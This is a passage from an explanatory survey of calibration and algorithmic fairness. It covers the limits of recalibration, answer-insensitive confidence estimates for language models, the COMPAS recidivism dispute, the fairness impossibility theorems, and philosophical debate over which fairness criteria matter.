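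Decisions based on these predictions have the same limit. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that if outcome rates never fall as scores rise, recalibrating the scores achieves no more than applying a different cut-off to the old ones. It also derives bounds on how much a user who has already recalibrated still loses because of grouping loss. For the lender with a cut-off of 20% and a prediction of 0.3 for everyone, the bounds are 0 and 0.31 units per applicant, and the actual figure is 25 / 100 = 0.25. The lower bound is 0 because the same amount of grouping loss could occur with every applicant's risk at or above the cut-off, and the lender would then lose nothing by refusing everyone. If the average risk is exactly at the cut-off, any grouping loss leaves the lender worse off.

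The same team tested these ideas on hate-speech detection, with 6 language models, 14 datasets and 11 cut-offs. Isotonic regression brought larger gains than the more elaborate recalibration methods, which suggests that recalibration had reached its limit. Retraining the last layer of the model, or training a second model on the inputs and the first model's scores, improved decisions further. Both methods use information that the scores alone do not contain, but one version of the second took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. Correcting the scores separately in different regions of the data took less computation but gained less. The estimated harm to decisions from grouping loss explained about half of the variation in how much these methods gained over recalibration. The ECE, the Brier score and the AUROC each explained a tenth or less, so none of them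 is a good guide to whether a model needs more than recalibration.

### Confidence estimates that ignore the answer

Developers often attach a confidence estimate to a language model's answer, which is an estimated probability that the answer is correct. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) shows that such an estimate can score well on the usual measures even if it doesn't depend on the answer.

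One simulation used 100,000 questions with 10 answers each. Every question had a random difficulty d between 0 and 1, and each of its answers was correct with probability 1 − d. One estimator gave all answers to a question the same confidence, 1 − d. Another gave every answer a confidence of 0.5.

| Estimator | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows which answers are correct | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
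| Uses only the question's difficulty | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The constant estimator again predicts only the group average, and its AUROC shows this. The flaw in the difficulty-based estimator is harder to detect. Its resolution is 0.08, but all of this comes from differences between questions, just as the redlining bank's scores separate neighbourhoods but not the people who live in them. It can still help decide which questions to pass to a human expert, but it can't help choose between two answers to the same question.

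Sensitivity is a new measure meant to expose this. The researchers sample ten answers to each question, and another language model groups them by meaning. Sensitivity compares the differences in confidence between the largest and smallest groups with the differences inside the largest group. It is zero if the confidence does not change with the meaning of the answer.

Xia and colleagues then evaluated ten real methods on 11 language models and four sets of factual questions. For four of the methods, the table shows each method's average results across the models on SciQ, which contains science questions, and PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects.

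| Method | SciQ: ECE | SciQ: AUROC | SciQ: sensitivity | PopQA: ECE | PopQA: AUROC | PopQA: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Score | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| P(IK) | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Platt scaling | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.04 |

Attention Score, which uses the model's internal attention patterns, had the lowest ECE of all ten methods on SciQ but was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. P(IK) is a real counterpart of the difficulty-based estimator. It uses the model's internal state at the end of the question, before there is an answer, so its sensitivity is zero by design. It still ranked best on average across all the measures. A similar method that uses the state at the end of the answer had a sensitivity of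 0.21 on SciQ and 0.10 on PopQA, but its ECE was higher than P(IK)'s on both.

The last two rows illustrate the proof about recalibration. Sequence likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer, and Platt scaling adjusts that probability. The adjustment worsened the ECE on SciQ and improved it on PopQA, but did not change the AUROC on either.

These rows also show a weakness of the sensitivity measure. Platt scaling reduced sensitivity from 0.17 to 0.04 on SciQ by bringing the confidence values closer together, even though it kept the order of the answers. A method can therefore have low sensitivity because its confidence values span a narrow range, even if it distinguishes between answers. The measure also ignores correctness, so it does not reward a method for rightly giving low confidence to two different wrong answers. The result for P(IK) is not in doubt,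 but the low values for some other methods are weaker evidence that they ignore the answer. All the questions were in English, so the results do not show how such estimates behave in other languages, including the African languages that a separate study has examined.

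## Calibration within groups against equal error rates: the impossibility theorems

The Broward County records in the previous section became well known through a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which developed the score, disputed this, as did three criminal justice researchers. Both sides used the same records but different tests of fairness. Two theorems soon showed that when groups reoffend at different rates, a score can pass all of these tests only in special cases.

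### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, which Broward County used mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 and matched them with criminal records. They treated scores of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels "medium" or "high", as high risk. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, although arrests are a flawed record of crime. The table shows the results for 6,150 Black and white defendants.

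| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years (base rate) | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| High-risk label, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| High-risk label, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Low-risk label, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Low-risk label, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
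| Share of the high-risk group who were rearrested | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people not rearrested who had a high-risk label, which is 805 / 1,795 for Black defendants. The false negative rate is the share of people rearrested who had a low-risk label. ProPublica based its charge of bias on these two rows. Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label.

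In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) calculates that if a high-risk label always leads to a harsher penalty, the average penalty for people who don't reoffend differs between the groups by the extra penalty times the gap in false positive rates. For example, if the label added 100 days of detention, then among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would be detained 21 days longer on average than white defendants.

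Northpointe relied on the last row of the table, which shows that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp made a similar argument about the scores in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Rearrest rates for Black and white defendants were 35% and 29% at low risk, 56% and 53% at medium risk, and 75% and 73% at high risk. Once a statistical model included a defendant's score, age and sex, adding race did not significantly improve its predictions. The AUROC was 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants.

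Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. When they counted only scores of 8 or more as high-risk, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white ones, but the ratio between the two rates grew. The false negative rates rose to 62% and 80%, respectively.

ProPublica replied to Northpointe that the score might serve judges well but looked very different to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals. A judge who sees the label wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely they are to be labeled high-risk.

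The data also contain an error in ProPublica's method, which *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found had inflated the share of reoffenders. Correcting it lowers the two-year reoffending rate for all defendants combined from 45.1% to 36.2%, so the base rates in the table are probably too high. The error also affects the accuracy of the labels, but it has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

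### The competing criteria

The two sides' tests correspond to the first three criteria in this table. The last two criteria apply the idea of equal error rates to the scores themselves.

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Calibration within groups | In each group, a share v of the people with score v have the outcome |
| Predictive parity | Among people labelled high-risk, the outcome is equally common in each group |
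| Error-rate balance, or equalized odds | The false positive rate and the false negative rate are the same in each group |
| Balance for the negative class | People without the outcome have the same average score in each group |
| Balance for the positive class | People with the outcome have the same average score in each group |

COMPAS scores are not probabilities, so Flores and colleagues could test only whether the same score corresponded to the same risk in both groups. If so, one recalibration function can turn the scores into probabilities that are calibrated within both groups.

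Calibration within groups does not guarantee predictive parity. Suppose everyone above the high-risk cut-off has a calibrated score of either 0.6 or 0.9. If one group has 100 people at each score, 75% of its high-risk members have the outcome. If another group has 100 people at 0.6 and 50 at 0.9, 70% do.

### Why predictive parity conflicts with equal error rates

Chouldechova derived an equation that connects the error rates to the base rate. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people have the outcome. A share 1 − FNR of them have a high-risk label, where FNR is the false negative rate, so there are pN(1 − FNR) true positives. The other (1 − p)N people include (1 − p)N × FPR false positives, where FPR is the false positive rate.

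The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of true positives among everyone labelled high-risk. There are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive, which gives

(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives the identity

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only the first factor can differ between them. So the group with the higher base rate has the higher false positive rate, unless the labels are always right or always wrong.

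Suppose that the base rates are 51% and 39%, and that in both groups the PPV is 0.65 and the FNR is 0.35. The false positive rates are then

0.51/0.49 × 0.35/0.65 × 0.65 = 36.4%

and

0.39/0.61 × 0.35/0.65 × 0.65 = 22.4%.

With 1,000 people in each group, the first has about 179 false positives among 490 people without the outcome, and the second has about 137 among 610. The first group has more false positives because it has more true positives, and it also has fewer people without the outcome. Both differences raise its false positive rate.

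A developer can choose which rate differs. The next table keeps the second group's rates fixed and shows three possibilities for the first group.

| | PPV | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second group (base rate 39%) | 65% | 35% | 22.4% |
| First group (base rate 51%), unequal false positive rate | 65% | 35% | 36.4% |
| First group, unequal false negative rate | 65% | 60.1% | 22.4% |
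| First group, unequal PPV | 75.1% | 35% | 22.4% |

*Fairness Metrics* (2020) describes the first possibility, in which predictive parity and equal false negative rates both hold, and advises developers to consider the resulting difference in false positive rates. The second avoids this difference, but the label then misses most of the first group's positive cases. The third equalises both error rates, but a high-risk label then means a risk of 75% in one group and 65% in the other.

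In the COMPAS data, none of these rates was exactly equal across the two groups. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants, and the identity splits that ratio into three factors. The difference in base rates contributes 1.63. The label also caught a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which contributes 1.38. Black defendants given the label were slightly more likely to reoffend than white defendants given it, which contributes 0.85. Because the base rates differed, equal predictive values would have made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable, but other combinations of rates would also have satisfied the identity.

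### Why calibrated scores cannot balance both classes

The conflict also arises for scores that have not been turned into labels. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that calibration within groups, balance for the negative class and balance for the positive class can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

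The proof is short. In a group with base rate p, let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. The average score of the whole group is p·y + (1 − p)·x. In a calibrated group, this must equal the base rate, because the predictions match the outcome rate at every score. Therefore

p = p·y + (1 − p)·x, or p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x.

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, which leaves two cases:

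- If y = 1, then x = 0. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so everyone with the outcome must have a score of 1 and everyone without it a score of 0. The predictions are perfect.
- If y is below 1, then p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates are equal.

Even scores that equal everyone's true risk can violate both balance conditions, as the loan example from the previous section shows. The default risk was 0.1 for 740 of the 1,000 white applicants and 560 of the 1,000 Black applicants, and 0.5 for the rest, so the base rates were 20.4% and 27.6%. If the bank scores everyone by their true risk, the scores are calibrated within both groups. But among people who will repay, the average score is 0.17 for white applicants and 0.22 for Black applicants. Among people who will default, the averages are 0.35 and 0.42.

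The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a test that estimates the chance of carrying a disease, where more women than men are carriers. Unless the test predicts perfectly, it must be miscalibrated for at least one sex, give non-carriers of one sex a higher average risk than non-carriers of the other, or give carriers of one sex a higher average risk than carriers of the other.

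The proof uses only one consequence of calibration, that each group's average score equals its base rate. Conditions weaker than full calibration can therefore also conflict with equal error rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Stewart and colleagues that equal error rates are incompatible with one weaker form of calibration. It also cites a proof that demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, is incompatible with both calibration and equal error rates when base rates differ.

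### How large the imbalance has to be

The equation in the proof also shows how large the gap must be. If people with the outcome have the same average score y in both groups, then people without it in each group have an average score of x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). The table gives this average for each group in four cases.

| Base rates | x in each group if y = 0.6 | x in each group if y = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
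| 51% and 39% | 0.42 and 0.26 | 0.10 and 0.06 |
| 41% and 39% | 0.28 and 0.26 | 0.07 and 0.06 |

The gap is small if the base rates are close or the predictions are very accurate. With COMPAS's base rates and only moderately accurate predictions, it is large.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. Suppose that all three conditions hold to within a relative error of ε. Then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or people with the outcome have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

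f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

As ε approaches zero, so does f(ε), and the result becomes the exact theorem. For an error of 1%, f(ε) is 0.105. Two groups whose base rates differ by 12 percentage points, as in the COMPAS data, could then satisfy the conditions only if people with the outcome had an average score of at least 0.895. For an error of 5%, f(ε) is 0.32, so the theorem places no restriction on groups with a 12-point difference. A suitable model may still not exist for them, because the bound may be loose.

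### Equalising only one kind of error

Balance for one class is compatible with calibration within groups, but achieving both can require making one group's predictions worse. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, studied models that stay calibrated within groups and equalise x, 1 − y, or a weighted sum of the two. They call x and 1 − y the generalised false positive and false negative rates, because they equal the ordinary rates if every score is 0 or 1. In a calibrated group, the two rise and fall together, because p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x. A developer who cannot improve the predictions for the group with the higher error can therefore equalise the chosen error only by making the other group's predictions worse.

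Their method does this at random. For a share α of the group with better predictions, it replaces the score with the group's base rate. If the chosen error is g₁ in the worse-served group, g₂ in the better-served group, and g₀ when everyone in the better-served group gets the base rate, the required share is

α = (g₁ − g₂)/(g₀ − g₂).

Suppose the bank wants defaulters to have the same average score in both groups. The generalised false negative rate is 0.645 for white applicants and 0.581 for Black applicants, and it would be 0.724 if every Black applicant had a score of 0.276. The bank therefore has to replace the real scores of α = 0.064/0.143, or about 45%, of Black applicants with 0.276. With the earlier cut-off of 20%, it would refuse everyone whose score it replaced, and the number of Black applicants it accepts would fall from 560 to about 309. Among people who repay, the gap between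 the two groups' average scores would also grow, from 0.06 to 0.08.

Equalising the average score of people who repay is impossible here. That average is 0.22 for Black applicants, but it would be only 0.204 for white applicants even if they were all given their group's base rate as their score. Pleiss and colleagues found the same problem in the COMPAS data. Matching the generalised false positive rate of Black defendants would have required predictions for white defendants that were worse than giving them all the base rate.

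Their other two experiments gave better results. In an income dataset, they made the generalised false negative rates equal for men and women, but the gap in false positive rates grew. In a heart disease dataset, they compared middle-aged adults with seniors and gave false negatives three times the weight of false positives. The weighted combination of the two error rates was already nearly equal across the two groups, so little had to change.

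Pleiss and colleagues call their method unsatisfactory because it makes predictions worse for one group and chooses the affected people at random. They also prove that no other calibrated solution has lower error if the developer cannot improve the original predictions. Adding a second, different equality condition of this kind would again require perfect predictions. For COMPAS, they conclude that it would be most useful to improve predictions for Black defendants by using more data or more informative variables.

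### Calibrated scores with equal error rates at one cut-off

The theorems apply when both requirements concern the same output, either the scores or the labels. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) instead require the scores to be calibrated within groups and the labels to have equal error rates. This is often possible with a single cut-off for everyone.

In the last row of the earlier table of possibilities, both groups have a false positive rate of 22.4% and a false negative rate of 35%. In the group with a base rate of 51%, about 75% of people labelled high-risk and 32% of the rest have the outcome. In the other group, the figures are 65% and 22%. If each person's score is the outcome rate among people in their group with the same label, the scores are calibrated within both groups. A cut-off of 0.5 for both groups then reproduces the labels, so the error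 rates are also equal.

Neither theorem rules this out. The labels lack predictive parity, and the scores lack balance, since people without the outcome have an average score of 0.42 in the first group and 0.32 in the second.

Reich and Vijaykumar prove that labels can come from calibrated scores with cut-off c if, in every group, at least a share c of the people labelled high-risk have the outcome and less than a share c of the others do. The developer then needs data informative enough to produce labels that meet these conditions and have equal error rates. Reich and Vijaykumar's algorithm searches for the most accurate calibrated scores that produce such labels, but it has to change some scores at random. It guarantees equal error rates only at the chosen cut-off or within a narrow range around it.

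On COMPAS, with a cut-off of 0.54, the algorithm removed the racial differences in error rates and preserved calibration. This is consistent with the result of Pleiss and colleagues, who tried to equalise average scores rather than error rates at a cut-off.

In a second test, they used a US household survey to predict whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. They aimed to approve the same share of creditworthy people with more and less education. The most accurate model approved 79.5% of creditworthy people in the more educated group and 66.1% in the less educated one. The algorithm brought both to 72.7% and raised the lender's loss from 0.517 to 0.532. A model without the sensitive variables approved fewer creditworthy people in both groups (60.3% and 51.8%) and had a higher loss, 0.591.

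A simpler way to change the error rates is to keep the calibrated scores but use a different cut-off for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, the same as the first group's. Two people with the same risk can then receive different labels because they belong to different groups.

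Calibration within groups is also compatible with equal discrimination, in the statistical sense. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) describes two groups with base rates of 2/3 and 1/3, calibrated scores and the same AUROC. In a smaller example, half the people in one group have a risk of 0.4 and half have 0.9, while half the people in the other group have a risk of 0.1 and half have 0.6. If everyone's score is their true risk, the AUROC is 0.77 in both groups, because the risks in the second group are one minus the risks in the first. Yet people without the outcome have an average score of 0.47 in the first group and 0.25 in the second. COMPAS showed a similar pattern, with nearly equal AUROCs and very different false positive rates.

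### Accepting small differences

In practice, an organisation may accept error rates that differ by a few percentage points between groups. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) conclude in *The Possibility of Fairness* that with a small tolerance, many models can have roughly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and PPVs, even if the base rates differ moderately. Experiments on five real datasets supported this.

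Chouldechova's identity shows how much it can help to allow some difference between groups. With base rates of 51% and 39%, equal PPVs and equal false negative rates produced a 14-point gap in false positive rates. If each rate may differ between the groups by up to 5 points, the following combination is possible.

| | Base rate 51% | Base rate 39% |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 70% | 65% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 35% |
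| False positive rate | 26.8% | 22.4% |

These rates are consistent with the identity, but a model may not be able to achieve them with the available data, and a common cut-off may not produce them. Here the group with the higher base rate has the higher false negative rate, the opposite of the pattern in the COMPAS data.

Bell and colleagues also found that approximate equality can be easier to achieve when resources are limited, for example when a programme has few places. The identity may partly explain why. If the PPV is 65% and a programme reaches only 10% of the people with the outcome in each group, the false positive rates are 5.6% and 3.4%. The gap is only about 2 points, but the first rate is still 1.6 times the second, the same ratio as between 36.4% and 22.4%. This gap would be within a tolerance set in percentage points but might exceed a limit on the ratio.

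## Which of the criteria fairness requires

The theorems prove that the criteria conflict, but this is a moral problem only if fairness requires all of them. Several philosophers and computer scientists argue that it does not, and describe predictions or decisions that seem entirely fair but still produce unequal error rates. Critics reply that these cases leave out what makes predictions about people unfair.

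### Unequal error rates under a single standard

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that error rates usually differ even when a decision maker holds everyone to the same standard. Their argument has three premises:

1. It is fair to apply the same risk cut-off to everyone, using accurate estimates of each person's risk.
2. The distribution of risk generally differs between groups.
3. When it does, a single cut-off generally produces different error rates.

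It follows that unequal error rates do not by themselves show unfair treatment.

Suppose a judge detains every defendant whose risk of reoffending is at least 50%. This is the best cut-off if preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm. There are two groups of 100 defendants. Each defendant has a risk of either 20% or 60%, and the judge knows which.

| | Group A | Group B |
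|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0.2 (released) | 50 | 80 |
| Risk of 0.6 (detained) | 50 | 20 |
| Would reoffend if released | 40 | 28 |
| False positive rate | 20/60 = 33% | 8/72 = 11% |
| False negative rate | 10/40 = 25% | 16/28 = 57% |

The judge ignores group membership, yet the false positive rate is three times as high in group A as in group B. To equalise the two rates, the judge would have to detain 20 people from group B whose risk is only 0.2, or release about 33 people from group A whose risk is 0.6.

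Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether two groups face the same standard depends on the people at the margin, close to the cut-off, but error rates also count people far from it, so they can change when the standard does not. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors start pursuing minor drug offences that mostly involve one group. If this brings 75 more people with a risk of 0.2 into group A, the judge releases them all and the group's false positive rate falls from 33% to 17%. The judge still detains the same 50 people, and the group is arguably worse off because of the extra arrests.

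In Broward County, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that if the best cut-off is 25%, the best way to equalise false positive rates is to use 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (They swap the two figures in one sentence, but only this order fits their explanation.) White defendants would then face too strict a standard. Black communities would also suffer if, as is common, victims of violent crime live in the same community as the offender.

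In *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019) measure departures from the single standard, which they credit to Simoiu and colleagues. They calculate the share of people whose decision differs from the one that a single cut-off on true risk would give. In the example, this share is zero under the judge's original rule and 10% if the judge detains the 20 lower-risk people. In their experiments on simulated and real data, the share rose when they put more weight on equality between groups.

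The first premise is open to two objections. One is that nobody knows people's true risks. Biswas and colleagues note that estimating them requires accurate outcomes from a representative sample, and a lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The other is that a single cut-off is best only if the same mistake does equal harm whoever it is made about. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that separate cut-offs may be justified if, for instance, detention does more social harm in one group. This weakens the case for a single cut-off, but it does not support equal error rates, because the cut-offs that best reflect those harms need not make error rates equal.

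The argument doesn't show that unequal error rates are harmless either. A group's false positive rate can be high because the group is riskier or because the cut-off is harsher, and it's impossible to tell which from the rate alone.

### The mayor's complaint

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a related example. An algorithm predicts, a year in advance, the chance of rain on ten winter days in two cities. It gives 0.8 for every day in city A and 0.2 for every day in city B. It then rains on eight days in city A and two in city B, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated in both. But the forecast chance of rain on the days that turned out sunny was 0.8 in city A and only 0.2 in city B. The mayor of city A complains that the high forecasts for its sunny days hurt tourism, even though those days were as sunny as city B's.

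Hébert-Johnson and colleagues answer that nobody could have told the sunny days from the rainy ones in advance, but the difference between the cities was real. Error rates group the days by their actual weather, which the forecaster could not know beforehand. A forecast of 0.5 for both cities would satisfy the mayor, but it would be 0.3 too low for one city and 0.3 too high for the other.

This answer works only if the forecaster had no better information. If an available measurement could have identified the sunny days, the mayor could fairly complain that the forecaster ignored it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept this. When a group does better than predicted, they ask whether the algorithm overlooked something in the data or the group was just lucky, and this question leads them to multicalibration. They also accept that equalising error rates is a good idea in some contexts.

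### Hedden's coins and rooms

The groups in both of these examples have different base rates. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that even with equal base rates, a perfectly fair predictor can violate almost every popular criterion. The argument is as follows:

1. If fairness requires a criterion, no perfectly fair predictor can violate it.
2. The predictor in the coin case below is perfectly fair.
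3. That predictor violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, all except calibration within groups.
4. Therefore, fairness does not require any of those ten.

In the coin case, each person receives a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The people then go to room A or room B at random. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

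Hedden defends the second premise by pointing out that the predictor ignores the rooms. It uses only the label, which is clearly the relevant information and is not a proxy for the room. No other predictor can be expected to do as well. "Unfair" here means unfair to individuals because they belong to a certain group.

Suppose room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as labelled, each room has 10 heads among 20 people.

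| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people whose coin lands heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coin lands tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of heads among people predicted heads | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails among people predicted tails | 87.5% | 60% |
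| Wrong predictions | 20% | 40% |
| People predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| People predicted heads, divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Every row differs between the rooms because the coins in room A are easier to predict. Calibration within groups holds because coins with the same label have the same chance of heads in either room. The theorems do not rule out satisfying all the criteria when base rates are equal, but an accurate predictor may still violate some of them.

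One objection is that a prediction about a coin cannot be unfair because nothing depends on it. Hedden replies that this concedes that the predictor is fair and attributes any unfairness to the decisions people base on its predictions. Some philosophers also hold that a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. Finally, if we added prizes and penalties that depended on the predictions, the predictor would still not be unfair to anyone because of their room.

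Hedden acknowledges that rooms are not like race, which has been a basis of oppression and influences people's circumstances. A second version of the case therefore replaces the coins with any real behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, and allows the information used in the prediction to reflect past injustice. Each score is assumed to match the person's true probability of that behaviour, and people are assigned to rooms at random. The predictor can still violate the ten criteria, although it does not treat anyone unfairly on the basis of their room.

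This argument only counts against the other criteria. Hedden argues for calibration within groups because, without it, the same score would be evidence of different risks for people in different groups, which seems to treat them differently because of their group. Hedden concludes only that calibration may be necessary for fairness, and doubts that it is sufficient, since fairness might also require a predictor to ignore group membership.

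Calibration within groups can conflict with the rule against using group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but we know that every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 0.3 chance. A predictor then has to use the room to be calibrated within both groups. In that case, Hedden would rather give up the rule.

### Replies to Hedden

*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply in which Hertweck and three other researchers argue that morally different types of prediction need different fairness constraints. A coin's label describes that coin alone, but most predictions about people rely on data about other people who resemble them. Fairness might therefore require a criterion for these predictions even if it does not require it for labelled coins. This reply leaves Hedden's argument valid but limits its conclusion to fewer types of prediction.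 The second version of the case answers the reply only in part, because it assumes that each person's score matches their true probability, which data about similar people cannot guarantee.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, instead challenges the argument in favor of calibration, which is that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. Each person belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated in some but not others. In Hu's example, an algorithm gives a score of 8, meaning a risk of 80%, to equal numbers of people from eight groups. The table shows how many of them have the outcome.

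| People with a score of 8 | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| All | 92.5% | 67.5% | 80% |

The score is calibrated by race, by age and by the two combined, but not by sex. Emily is a white woman aged 20. Her risk is 80% if we classify her as white or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% if we classify her as a woman, and 70% if we use her race, age and sex together. Philosophers call the choice between such groups the reference class problem. Hu argues that we can use calibration within racial groups to interpret Emily's score only if race is the right way to classify her. Hu adds that anyone who knew the right group for each person could look up that group's outcome rate and would not need the score to be calibrated.

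Calibration in every possible group would avoid the problem, but only a perfect predictor can achieve it, because we can always define a group of the people an imperfect predictor gets wrong. Hu adds that this difficulty is hard to see in simple cases like Hedden's, because the only description we have of each person is their room.

Hu's argument weakens the claim that calibration within a few groups guarantees equal treatment more than it weakens the claim that fairness requires such calibration. A user who takes these scores at face value will, on average, overestimate women's risk and underestimate men's. Calibrating the scores by sex would correct that average error, even if it did not establish Emily's individual risk.

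The coin case also does not rule out some weaker criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a proposal by Eva (2022) that differences in groups' average scores should match differences in their base rates. The coin predictor satisfies this criterion because the average score and the base rate are both 0.5 in each room. The encyclopedia questions the intuition behind the proposal, since many people think it is fair for airports to screen everyone's bags even though some passengers pose more risk than others.

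Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker criterion than calibration, which they call Spanning. Every calibrated predictor satisfies Spanning, but unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with equal error rates outside trivial cases. If fairness requires only Spanning, and not calibration, then fairness need not conflict with equal error rates.

### The case for comparing error rates

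Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that equal predictive accuracy concerns what we should believe, while fairness usually concerns what we should do. In one of Hellman's examples, a doctor recommends rabies shots for a baby after a parent finds a bat in the house. The doctor thinks the baby is very unlikely to have rabies, but untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should find John liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one. As in the umbrella example, the right decision depends on how bad each mistake would be as well as on the probability.

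The balance between false positives and false negatives can reflect how serious a decision maker considers each kind of error. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A court that applied this standard to white defendants, but convicted Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not, would be unfair. Hellman compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups, because a difference in this ratio may indicate a similar double standard.

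Hellman concedes that this comparison can mislead. The judge in the earlier example gives mistakes the same weight in both groups, but the ratio is about 1.3 in group A and 0.2 in group B. Blackstone's ratio applies to people with similar evidence against them, while a group's error rates combine people with strong and weak evidence. Hellman concludes that unequal ratios are a reason to investigate, especially when one group has suffered discrimination, but are not unfair in themselves.

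The investigation should look for two problems. The data may be wrong, for instance because arrests reflect policing as well as crime. Or the data may be accurate but reflect an earlier injustice. For example, if Black pupils left school early because their schools were worse, and leaving school early predicts reoffending, a score that uses education would turn the first injustice into a reason for harsher treatment later. Hellman calls this "compounding injustice". The mayor's complaint doesn't raise this moral problem, because city A's rain is not the result of past mistreatment.

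Hedden also accepts that a violated criterion can be evidence of unfairness, so the two positions differ mainly over how much attention that evidence deserves.

Other philosophers ask whether anyone could have prevented the errors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone (2023) consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and developers could improve it without unreasonably harming predictions for others. By this standard, the coin predictor is not unfair, because nobody can improve it, but a model could be unfair if its developers had collected too little data about a minority. Errors that developers could have prevented are a clearer reason to object than unequal error rates alone.

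Hellman likewise recommends making predictions more accurate, if necessary by using race to decide how to interpret other information. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones.

### Scores, decisions and institutions

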